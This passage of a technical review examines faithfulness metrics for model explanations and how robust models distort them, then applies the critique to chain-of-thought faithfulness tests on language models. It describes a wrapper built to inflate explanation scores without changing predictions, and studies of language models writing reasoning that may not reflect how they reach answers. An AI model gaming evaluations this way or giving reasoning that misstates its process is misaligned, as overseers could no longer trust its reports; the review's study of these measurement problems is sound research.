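Training on masked texts can change the property that the score measures. If a classifier relied only on "wonderful", masked training will often hide that word, so the classifier may learn to use "moving" as a back-up. Its answers on complete reviews could stay the same while its comprehensiveness score falls. A correct explanation of the new model would also have to reflect this added redundancy.

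Hooker and colleagues found that removing 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy by 76 points for the ordinary network and by 13 points for networks trained on images with that much missing. The latter networks saw no complete images in training, so training on a mix of complete and masked images may have a smaller effect.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar don't report how explanations score on RoBERTa without masked training. They reason that such scores would be invalid because the masked texts would be unfamiliar to the model. That is a good reason not to use the scores to measure faithfulness, but comparing them with the scores after masked training would still show how much the training changes the model's response to masks. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of a high score on their models comes from better explanations and how much from the changed response.

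To avoid measuring the wrong model, they propose deploying the one trained with masks. It performs as well on complete texts, so a developer loses little. This works for someone who wants to explain a new classifier, but not for someone asking whether an existing robust classifier is harder to explain than an existing fragile one, because the extra training could change the two by different amounts. Researchers could check for this by scoring random masking orders on both classifiers before and after the training.

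### Masking part of each word

Soft erasure is meant to change the input less abruptly, without any new training. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) mask random elements of each word's vector instead of removing whole words. If a word has an importance of 0.7, they set each element to zero with probability 0.7 to compute soft comprehensiveness, and keep each element with that probability to compute soft sufficiency. In both cases, they divide by the change in output from setting the whole input to zero.

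They tested the scores by how often each one rated a real explanation above a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, against 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, against 34.9% for the ordinary version. The improvement is clear, but chance alone would give 50%. Either the real explanations were often little better than random ones, or the scores are still poor at telling them apart.

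Soft erasure also has a problem that ordinary erasure avoids by fixing the number of words. Under Zhao and Aletras's formulas, an explanation that gives every word an importance of 1 gets a value of 1 on both scores, whichever words the model relies on, because soft comprehensiveness removes the entire text and soft sufficiency keeps all of it. Uniformly high importance could explain one of their examples, in which integrated gradients gave the words of a news story nearly equal importance and scored 0.997 and 0.962. *Noiser* (2025) uses the sum of the two soft scores to evaluate explanations of large language models. With the same formulas, that sum would be 2 for an explanation that gives every word an importance of 1.

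The scores also treat fragile and robust models unequally. Suppose we rescale the attributions in the ten-word review so that "wonderful" has an importance of 1, "moving" has 0.67 and the other words have 0. Suppose also that masking a share of a word's vector removes the same share of its contribution. The output then drops by 0.56 for Model A, the fragile model, and by 0.16 for Model B, the robust one. After the division, soft comprehensiveness is 1.17 for Model A and 1.34 for Model B, so the robust model now scores higher, though by a smaller margin, even though the same explanation is correct for both.

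### Filling the gap with something else

For images, researchers can also replace the missing pixels with something more natural than black or grey. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, repaints masked regions with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The classifier then receives a coherent picture. The paper reports that its method, FUD, rates explanations significantly differently than earlier tests do, and argues that FUD's ratings are more reliable.

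FUD should help compare models, since a network's reaction to black patches no longer affects its score. But the repainting can restore the evidence the mask was meant to remove. If the mask covers a dog's head but not its body, the diffusion model may paint another head, and a classifier that relied on the head will keep its answer. The score therefore depends partly on the diffusion model. Realistic filling also doesn't remove differences in confidence between robust and ordinary networks, which affect Deletion and Insertion whatever fills the gap.

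The choice of filling can decide which explanation method looks best. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) compares zeros, values interpolated from nearby features, and its own proposal, values taken from an adversarial version of the same input. It tests all three on images, sounds and recordings of brain activity. The table shows the image results, averaged over three datasets and three networks. Each score is the average loss of accuracy as more of the top-ranked pixels are replaced, divided by the loss when the whole image is replaced. Higher is better.

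| Explanation | Zeros | Interpolated values | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Plain gradients | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| Random order | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

Integrated gradients rank first when the masked inputs are filled with zeros, and Grad-CAM does no better than a random order. With either of the other fillings, Grad-CAM ranks first and easily beats the random order. Zeros damage these networks so much that even a random order scores 0.763, which leaves little room for a good explanation to score better.

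Hsieh, Fang and Wei also tested whether explanation methods rank in the same order when the most important features are masked first as when the least important are masked first. On ImageNet, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was between −0.62 and −0.31 with zeros, depending on the network, so methods that did well in one test tended to do badly in the other. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.82 with interpolated values and between 0.49 and 0.61 with adversarial ones. Across 48 combinations of data, network and type of feature, adversarial values gave the best agreement in 30. They warn that agreement doesn't prove a test is unbiased, because interpolation can produce high agreement by leaving useful information in the image.

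*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports a similar result for text. It compared how explanation methods ranked on a language model trained for the task and on a general instruction-following model. The rankings differed between the two models when the test replaced words with placeholders, deleted them or blocked attention to them. The paper suggests that inputs altered in these ways are unfamiliar to the instruction-following model.

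None of these comparisons is between a robust model and a fragile one. Hsieh, Fang and Wei's method might work for such a comparison, because they set the strength of the attack so that replacing the whole input brings accuracy down to about chance. A robust network would therefore face a stronger attack, which should cancel some of its general advantage. They say their results may depend on the network's robustness, but they don't test this.

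### Raising the scores without changing the predictions

So far, the odd responses to masks have been accidents. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, produced them on purpose. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. They built a wrapper around an existing classifier that raises comprehensiveness and sufficiency while leaving ordinary predictions and explanations as they were:

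1. For every training text, make two extra versions, one with only the top-ranked 10% of the words and one with only the rest.
2. Train a second BERT to recognize whether a text is complete, an explanation on its own or a text without its explanation, and which label the explanation was for.
3. When the text is complete, return the original classifier's answer.
4. When it is an explanation on its own, return a probability of 1 for that label. When the explanation is missing, return 0.

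The results for film reviews are below. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores, which makes the highest possible sum 1. The classifier's F1 score on complete reviews was 92.4 both with and without the wrapper.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness plus sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
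| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

Comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59, and by 0.63 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 and 0.20 respectively, largely because the original classifiers were already fairly confident when given the explanation alone. With the wrapper, random words scored far higher than LIME did without it. On two other datasets, F1 fell by up to 1.5 points because the second BERT sometimes misclassified complete texts as masked.

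The sum of the two scores is especially easy to manipulate. Using the earlier notation, with r for the words in the explanation, it works out as

(f(x) − f(x without r)) + (f(r alone) − f(x)) = f(r alone) − f(x without r)

The output on the complete text, f(x), cancels out, so for a given explanation and predicted class, the sum depends only on the model's response to two damaged texts.

The experiment shows that two models with the same predictions and explanations can differ by more than 0.6 in comprehensiveness, far more than most of the gains researchers have credited to better training. It doesn't show that the gap between ordinary classifiers like BERT and RoBERTa is an artefact, because they don't contain the wrapper used in the experiment.

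ROAR would remove the wrapper's advantage, because the retrained models wouldn't include the wrapper. Training the whole system on masked texts with their correct labels should also weaken that advantage. Normalized AOPC might not help, because a wrapper that recognizes an explanation's masks could make that explanation's masking order the most damaging.

Using a separate model trained on masked text doesn't solve the problem either. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which trains a second classifier on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can recover the right label from the explanation alone. They made "explanations" using only the original classifier's predicted label, by picking the words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, EVAL-X's classifier got 83.7% of the labels right, and with 100 words it got 92.4%, almost the same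 as the original classifier's 92.5% on complete reviews.

Training a model for a large drop, as Xie and colleagues did, could unintentionally produce the wrapper's behaviour. The model may learn to recognize when its top-ranked words are missing and lower its confidence.

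## Where robustness and explanation still conflict

Robust models would still do badly on some tests even if the masking score had none of these faults. Suppose every model had been trained on masked inputs, and the score corrected for each model's confidence and the range of scores that model allows. Some claims that explanations can contain would still never be true of a robust model.

Robustness and explanation conflict most clearly when the input is redundant. If a text contains both "wonderful" and "moving", and either word is enough for a positive label, removing just one of them doesn't change the prediction, even though each is a complete reason for it.

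### Three things an explanation can claim

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published faithfulness scores by the claim that each one tests:

- **Dependence:** the output depends on the named features, so disturbing them should change it. Comprehensiveness and AOPC test this.
- **Retained support:** the named features are enough to support the output. Sufficiency and Insertion test this.
- **Correspondence:** the attribution values predict how much the output will change. One such score is infidelity, the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual change.

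Because a list of important words doesn't indicate which of these is meant, Shanklin and colleagues think that requiring explanations to be faithful isn't enough to determine which score to use, and that the choice has to depend on how people will use the explanation. Most of the evidence that robust models are hard to explain comes from tests of dependence. Masking fidelity and Deletion, which aren't among the eight scores, also test dependence.

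Three toy classifiers show how much the choice matters. Each gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if its condition holds and 0.1 otherwise. The explanation in the middle rows is the single word "wonderful". The last row uses the best possible attribution for each classifier, with masks that remove one word, the other, or both, each equally often.

| | Needs either word | Needs "wonderful" | Needs both words |
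|---|---|---|---|
| Masks needed to flip the prediction | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest possible infidelity | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The redundant classifier is the hardest to flip, and comprehensiveness is the only metric that ranks it alone in last place. The classifier has a perfect sufficiency score, and on infidelity it ties with the classifier that needs both words, which can be flipped by masking one word. Infidelity is calculated as if the effect of removing two words were the sum of their separate effects, which is false for both classifiers. It therefore penalizes models for combining words, whether or not the combination makes them robust.

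Naming both words raises the redundant classifier's comprehensiveness to 0.8, so the remaining conflict is about how long the explanation must be. If a classifier keeps its prediction whichever k words we mask, then by definition the prediction doesn't depend on any set of k words, and no improvement to the score can change that. When five words are interchangeable, any one of them is enough to support the prediction, but an explanation has to name all five before the prediction depends on the words it names. If a classifier instead needs all five words, its prediction depends on each one, but only the full set supports it.

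Whether the robust model is harder to explain then depends on what someone wants to know. One word is enough to check that the classifier had a good reason, for both the redundant classifier and the one that needs "wonderful". But finding out what would change the redundant classifier's prediction requires knowing about every back-up.

Tests of retained support can err in the other direction, by making robust models look too easy to explain. Model B gives an empty review an 88% chance of being positive, so nearly any words we keep will seem enough to support a positive prediction. The same problem occurs with a classifier that treats blank comments as harmless. Scoring an equal number of randomly chosen words would reveal it.

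A set of words can also be enough to support a label on its own but stop being enough when other words are restored. "Wonderful" supports a positive label until "hardly" reappears in front of it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) calls a selection stable if adding more features doesn't alter its explanatory power. The paper shows that weaker forms of stability can be guaranteed when masking features changes the classifier's output only gradually, and it gives a smoothing method that produces such classifiers with a small loss of accuracy. Robustness to masking therefore makes it easier to justify a claim that the selected words still support the label when others return, even though it makes it harder to show that the prediction depends on them.

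### Refusing credit for more than one reason

Shanklin and colleagues discuss a case where the choice of claim affects people. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors it scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose these reasons. Their procedure divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors, and the lender names the factors with the largest shares.

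In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

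Now suppose the penalty of 4 applies if either problem is present. The Shapley values and the notice stay the same, but correcting only one of the two problems no longer removes the penalty. The refusal withstands any single correction, just as the redundant classifier withstands any single mask. Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by their individual effects wouldn't work here either, because it would attribute the penalty to neither factor. The notice would then leave out the largest item in the applicant's score.

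They don't propose a rule to replace Shapley values. Part of the difficulty is that the explanation is a list of numbers. "Either of these problems was enough" is short, accurate and useful to an applicant, but a list of numbers can't express it. The OR and AND models, for example, had identical Shapley values. Some of the conflict between robustness and explanation would go away if explanations could name alternatives.

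### Stable explanations from stable models

Researchers also want explanations to be stable, meaning that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Robustness seems to help here. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has stable explanations without anyone having to alter them. But the robust model may be less accurate, as Kim and colleagues found.

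This should also hold for Shapley values. Suppose a small change to an input never moves the output by more than c, whichever features we mask. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so the same change can't move it by more than 2c. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* proves similar guarantees for several explanation methods, including SHAP and RISE. It assumes only that the model is smooth around most inputs, and the guarantees weaken as the probability of smoothness falls.

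Gradient maps require a stronger assumption of robustness, that the model's slopes also change slowly, because a slope can change a lot while the output barely changes. For example, 0.01 × sin(100x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope can go from 1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.03.

Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound that makes this explicit. For a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth activation function, they show that

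change in the gradient map ≤ (largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × (change in the input)

The bound covers only this one-layer case. Many image networks also use activation functions with a kink, where the slope jumps and the curvature is unbounded.

### Smoothing the explanation of a fragile model

Tan and Tian prove that combining a fragile model with a kernel, which averages the model's behaviour over nearby inputs, gives strictly more robust explanations. They also argue that, for any model, an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. Their proof of this trade-off is for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. They tested their claims on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

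A one-feature example shows both halves of the result. Let the model be f(x) = x + 0.1 × sin(50x), a straight line with a fine ripple. The ripple makes the model fragile. Moving x from 0 to 0.03 changes the output by 0.13, more than four times as much as the line alone would. The table compares the plain gradient at x = 0 with a SmoothGrad gradient computed with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Actual change |
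|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution at x = 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | |
| Attribution at x = 0.063 | −4.0 | 1.0 | |
| Predicted effect of raising x from 0 by 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Predicted effect of raising x from 0 by 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

SmoothGrad is perfectly stable here, but it hides the ripple that an attacker would use. The plain gradient is unstable because the model is, and it correctly describes how the model responds to tiny changes in the input. Without the ripple, both methods would give 1.0 everywhere, so a user wouldn't have to choose between them.

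The last row complicates the idea of a trade-off, since SmoothGrad is a much better guide to large changes. If we measure infidelity with random Gaussian changes of a given size, the SmoothGrad map for noise of that size is the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. Some smoothing can therefore make an explanation more faithful as well as more stable. In the MNIST experiments in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), increasing SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 made the maps steadily more stable, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

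How much smoothing harms an explanation depends on the claim we test. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) measures faithfulness by closeness to the plain gradient, and finds that heavier smoothing lowers faithfulness but makes the maps more stable when training is repeated. The unsmoothed map is perfect by this definition, so smoothing can only lower the score. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) also treats smoothing as a loss of faithfulness. It argues that methods such as Grad-CAM get smoother maps by explaining a surrogate instead of the network itself, and it defines and measures the resulting "explanation gap".

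*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion using different scores. Its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual scores, including Insertion and Deletion, but significantly raised it on "robust" versions of those scores. The paper suggests that the unsmoothed explanations had overfitted to non-robust features or artefacts. But if the network relies on those features, a faithful explanation should show them. The unsmoothed explanation would be more useful to someone trying to find out why a network is easy to attack.

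### Steadier on one score, less steady on another

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, concludes that all the findings in the literature tie the robustness of explanations to that of models. Later results are less uniform. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* reports that adversarially trained models have more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. Bhusal and colleagues found that even on small datasets, whether adversarial training helps depends on how one measures stability.

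They compared three versions of each image classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a smoothing block. They used two measures of stability, both of which consider only altered images that keep the same predicted class. For input-side stability, they added random noise to the image and measured how similar the new map looked to the old one. Adversarial training improved this on all three datasets. For output-side stability, they used a score called relative output stability (ROS), where lower is better:

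ROS = the largest value, over nearby images, of (relative change in the map) / (change in the network's outputs)

The outputs here are the class totals before the network turns them into probabilities. The table gives ROS for plain gradients.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
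| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made ROS worse on every dataset, and the same happened with integrated gradients. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which robust networks produce sparser maps, but those maps can change even when the output barely does.

Another possible explanation, which they don't discuss, is the formula itself. Suppose noise changes the maps of two networks by the same 10%, but moves one network's outputs by 2 and the other's by 0.5. Their ROS values are 0.05 and 0.20, so the network with steadier outputs scores four times worse even though its map is equally steady. Halving all of a network's outputs would also double its ROS without changing its predictions or the relative changes in its maps. The masking scores have the same kind of fault, because robustness alone can worsen the result.

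Sparse attributions can also worsen the ROS score. ROS divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original attribution, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as much as a rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Adversarial training leaves more pixels with attributions close to zero, where a tiny absolute change can be a large relative one. Bhusal and colleagues don't report the change in the attribution maps separately from the change in the outputs, so we can't tell how much of the trade-off is real.

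Their remedy is to smooth the network instead of the explanation. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps after its first stage, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original maps. Because the explanation is still the plain gradient of the network that makes the predictions, this avoids the drawback that Tan and Tian describe. However, accuracy on ImageNette fell from 70.8% to 66.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and ROS both hardly changed. The improvement doesn't depend on the kind of blur. On ImageNette, replacing the Gaussian filter with a simple average brought ROS down to 2.52, better than the ordinary network.

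The explanations mostly remained faithful. On the masking test ROAD, the plain gradients of the smoothed ImageNette network scored 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the other two networks. With integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, however, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.28.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, without saying which network produced each map. The students rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it led them to trust the classification.

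| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Students often described the ordinary networks' maps as too noisy and the adversarially trained networks' maps as sharper but incomplete. These ratings measure plausibility. Relying on plausibility is risky, because the students trusted the adversarially trained networks more even though adversarial training had cut accuracy by about ten points on the datasets used, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

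### Instability that comes from the network

A stability score can also penalize an explanation for correctly describing an unstable network. For example, the rippled function's plain gradient changes from 6 to −4 because the function's slope does. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that we should require stable explanations only when the model is stable. It adds that researchers have seen most of the trouble when they make neighbouring inputs by masking words or pixels, and that networks can behave discontinuously on such inputs.

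Stability is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) describes a common formula for measuring it, which adds up the differences between the explanations of different inputs. A method that highlighted the centre of every image would get a perfect score because its explanations would never differ.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate the stability of an explanation method from that of the network. They object that a network can treat two images differently even when they look alike to a person. In one of their examples, a network misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image when the random noise was at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was at most 0.06. Their score, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attributions for an image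 and those for similar images. An image counts as similar if it is close to the original, has the same predicted class, and has a total for that class within δ of the original's. They train a small generative network for each test image to produce these similar images.

They tested OSR on pairs of networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. One network in each pair was well trained, and the other had made only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Sensitivity, an existing score, ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks, with integrated gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the badly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks in every pair.

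A score that describes only the explanation method should rank methods in the same order on every network, but the constant order could instead come from the size of the attributions. OSR, as they define it, uses raw distances, so dividing all of a method's attributions by ten would improve its score tenfold. Methods that produce small numbers would then do well on any network. The generated images are also less similar than the definition suggests. The published training penalty falls to zero only once the total for the predicted class has dropped by at least δ, which is 5 in their examples, so it pushes the generator towards images with a lower total for that class. They didn't test any adversarially trained networks, so we don't know whether OSR is independent of adversarial robustness, as they intend.

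Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by how well attributions track changes in the output. They ask whether stability and fidelity trade off within a trained network, as Tan and Tian argue.

Redundancy is a problem for any score that penalizes an explanation for changing when the output doesn't. In the classifier that needs either "wonderful" or "moving", each word has a Shapley value of 0.4. Masking "wonderful" leaves the output at 0.9 but raises the value of "moving" to 0.8. Both explanations are correct, but OSR would count the difference as instability. ROS would divide the difference by an output change of zero, or by the small minimum that the formula substitutes.

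The classifier that needs "wonderful" escapes this penalty because the same mask flips its prediction, and both scores leave out comparisons in which the predicted class changes. Small pixel noise rarely removes a whole piece of evidence, so the problem should be worse for text and for larger changes to images. Researchers could avoid it by checking whether each explanation is correct for its own input, instead of whether the two explanations look alike.

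## The same scoring rule applied to language models' written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test this reasoning much as they test attributions. They damage the written reasoning, ask the model to answer again, and count a changed answer as a sign that the model used what it wrote. A model whose answers don't change scores poorly, as it does on masking scores.

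### Cutting the reasoning short and planting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. In the corruption test, another model added a mistake to one sentence, and the original model continued the reasoning from there before answering.

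Both scores are the area over a curve that shows how often the answer stays the same. A higher score means the answer changes more often, which Lanham and colleagues treat as a sign of greater faithfulness. The table gives five of the eight tasks. The last column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Mistake score | Most answers that reasoning could change |
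|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 100% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 100% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 61% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 34% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 8% |

If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two answers must both be right, and so the same, on at least 92% of the questions. Reasoning can change at most 8% of the answers, however much they depend on it. The low score on ARC Easy is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers don't depend on its reasoning.

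Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They suggest that getting faithful reasoning may require a less capable model. But a more capable model may change its answer less often because it already gets more answers right without writing anything down.

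### Why an answer might not change

One of their questions says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct reasoning multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. When the planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model carried on from it, got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The test counts this as using the reasoning. If the answer had stayed at 7.2%, there would have been at least three possible reasons:

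- The model ignored the written steps.
- The model detected the mistake and corrected it.
- The model had another route to the answer, such as working it out again from the question.

Correcting a mistake requires reading the steps, so it is evidence that the model uses them. Most developers would also want models to correct mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) takes answers unaffected by mistakes in the steps as a sign that a model's answer isn't always aligned with its written reasoning. That follows if the model ignored the steps, but not if it wrote out a correction.

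Researchers could look for corrections in the text that the model writes after the planted mistake, although a silent correction would not appear there. The score does not distinguish among the three cases. It also includes some edits that gave the model nothing to correct, since Lanham and colleagues estimate only that at least 80% of the edits introduced a plausible mistake. They acknowledge that reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal process.

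### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, scored 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini, on up to six tasks. They split each piece of reasoning into sentences and calculated

Necessity = share of steps whose removal changes the answer

Sufficiency = share of steps that lead to the same answer when shown alone

Score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

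High sufficiency, meaning that an explanation is enough by itself, lowers this score but raises masking scores. Redundant reasoning is therefore penalized both for low necessity and for high sufficiency. If every step is a good enough reason for the answer, necessity is 0, sufficiency is 1 and the score is 0.

The table shows some of the results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last column comes from a separate test that shuffled the steps without removing any.

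| | Necessity | Sufficiency | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 22% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 19% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 91% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write "decorative" reasoning. They reject redundancy as an explanation. If a model had k independent routes to an answer, they argue, removing a step could disrupt at most one of them, so necessity could be at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality sets an upper limit on k, not a lower one. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as in the classifier that needs either "wonderful" or "moving".

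The prompts for both tests include the original review, so a model that can classify the review directly will give the same answer whichever steps are missing. Its necessity will be near 0 and its sufficiency near 100%, as GPT-5.4's are. These scores show that the model didn't need the steps, but the steps may still correctly describe why it called the review negative.

Necessity also depends on how one-sided the evidence is. Claude Opus had a necessity of 3% on artificial reviews with a single clear cue, and 35% when the cues conflicted. Removing one reasoning step can change a close decision but not an easy one, just as a few masks flip Model A but not Model B.

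Removing a step doesn't introduce an error for the model to correct, but the model might still notice the gap and fill it in. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that this would bias their estimate. Their score therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that repairs it or can reach the answer another way.

The high scores are doubtful for a different reason. Any mismatch with the model's earlier answer counts as a change, so missing or misread answers can raise the score. Such errors could explain why o4-mini matched its earlier answer in only 1.6% of the single-step tests, when it could still see the review and even guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty found one such error in the program that read Claude's answers on news topics. Correcting it raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its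 necessity score from 73% to 3.5%.

Misread answers may also affect the paper's best example of reasoning that helps even though no single step is needed. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of maths problems when asked for the answer alone and 96% with reasoning, yet its necessity was only 1.4%. But on the film reviews, its accuracy without reasoning was 3%, far below guessing, so the 2% on maths may not reflect its ability either.

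Basu and Chakraborty also showed models their own reasoning followed by a wrong answer and asked whether they agreed. Across 11 models, those with higher scores tended to agree more often (correlation 0.53, p = 0.09), though with so few models this could be chance. Basu and Chakraborty call the pattern a paradox and suggest that these models process the misleading input instead of ignoring it. The pattern is less puzzling if the score partly measures how easily an answer changes.

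### Correcting for letter preference and accuracy

A weak model may give the same answer with and without reasoning because it prefers a particular letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected for this in three families of openly available models. They divided the share of unchanged answers by how often a model picked the same letter before and after they shuffled the options, with no reasoning either time. Three imaginary models, each answering questions with four options, show what the correction does.

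| | Always picks A | Guesses at random | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer with and without reasoning | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Same letter after shuffling | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Corrected score (higher counts as less faithful) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The correction gives the two ignorant models the same score, as it should. But it gives the worst score to the model that is always right, without any information about how that model reasons. In Bentham and colleagues' data, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the raw score and 74% of the variation in the corrected one, partly because of how the formula is built. Bentham and colleagues advise against using changed answers to measure faithfulness. They suggest that capable models may hold the information from the written steps in their weights, which would give them another way to reach the answer.

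The same rule is still in use. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) gave four newer models 100 maths problems and scored each piece of reasoning as faithful if the model gave a different answer without reasoning. When Mehta drew five pieces of reasoning per problem instead of one, Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. Drawing more samples from the same model shouldn't change the average score of a sample, so the jump probably came from the measurement. One possible cause is unreadable answers, which could count as changed.

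### Comparing one edit with another

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ask whether a model responds more to a targeted edit than to an arbitrary one. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The first figure would look like gender bias without the second for comparison.

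The control edit has to be about as large as the targeted one. On one question about medical care, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. The control rewording therefore matched the targeted edit in the share of tokens changed. In a re-analysis of an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests found a significantly larger response to the targeted edit than to the rewording. The study had just 100 patient descriptions, so some real effects may have gone undetected. But the method detected a small gender bias in a larger set of biographies of professors and nurses.

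Repeating the same question wasn't an adequate control. Of the 14 effects that exceeded a model's random variation between answers, 12 disappeared when Yang and colleagues compared them with the effects of rewording. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for pictures, in which the image editor is told to redraw a scene and preserve its content.

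Yang and colleagues' main experiments test for bias, but the same comparison applies to written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty's shuffling test allows a rough version of it, since the order of the steps should hardly matter for judging a film review. In 11 of the 13 models with both results, shuffling the steps changed at least as many answers as removing one. For o4-mini, shuffling changed 91% of answers and removing a step changed 88%, so the model's high necessity is poor evidence that it needs the content of each step. Shuffling disturbs more of the text than removing one sentence does, so rewording a single step would be a fairer control.

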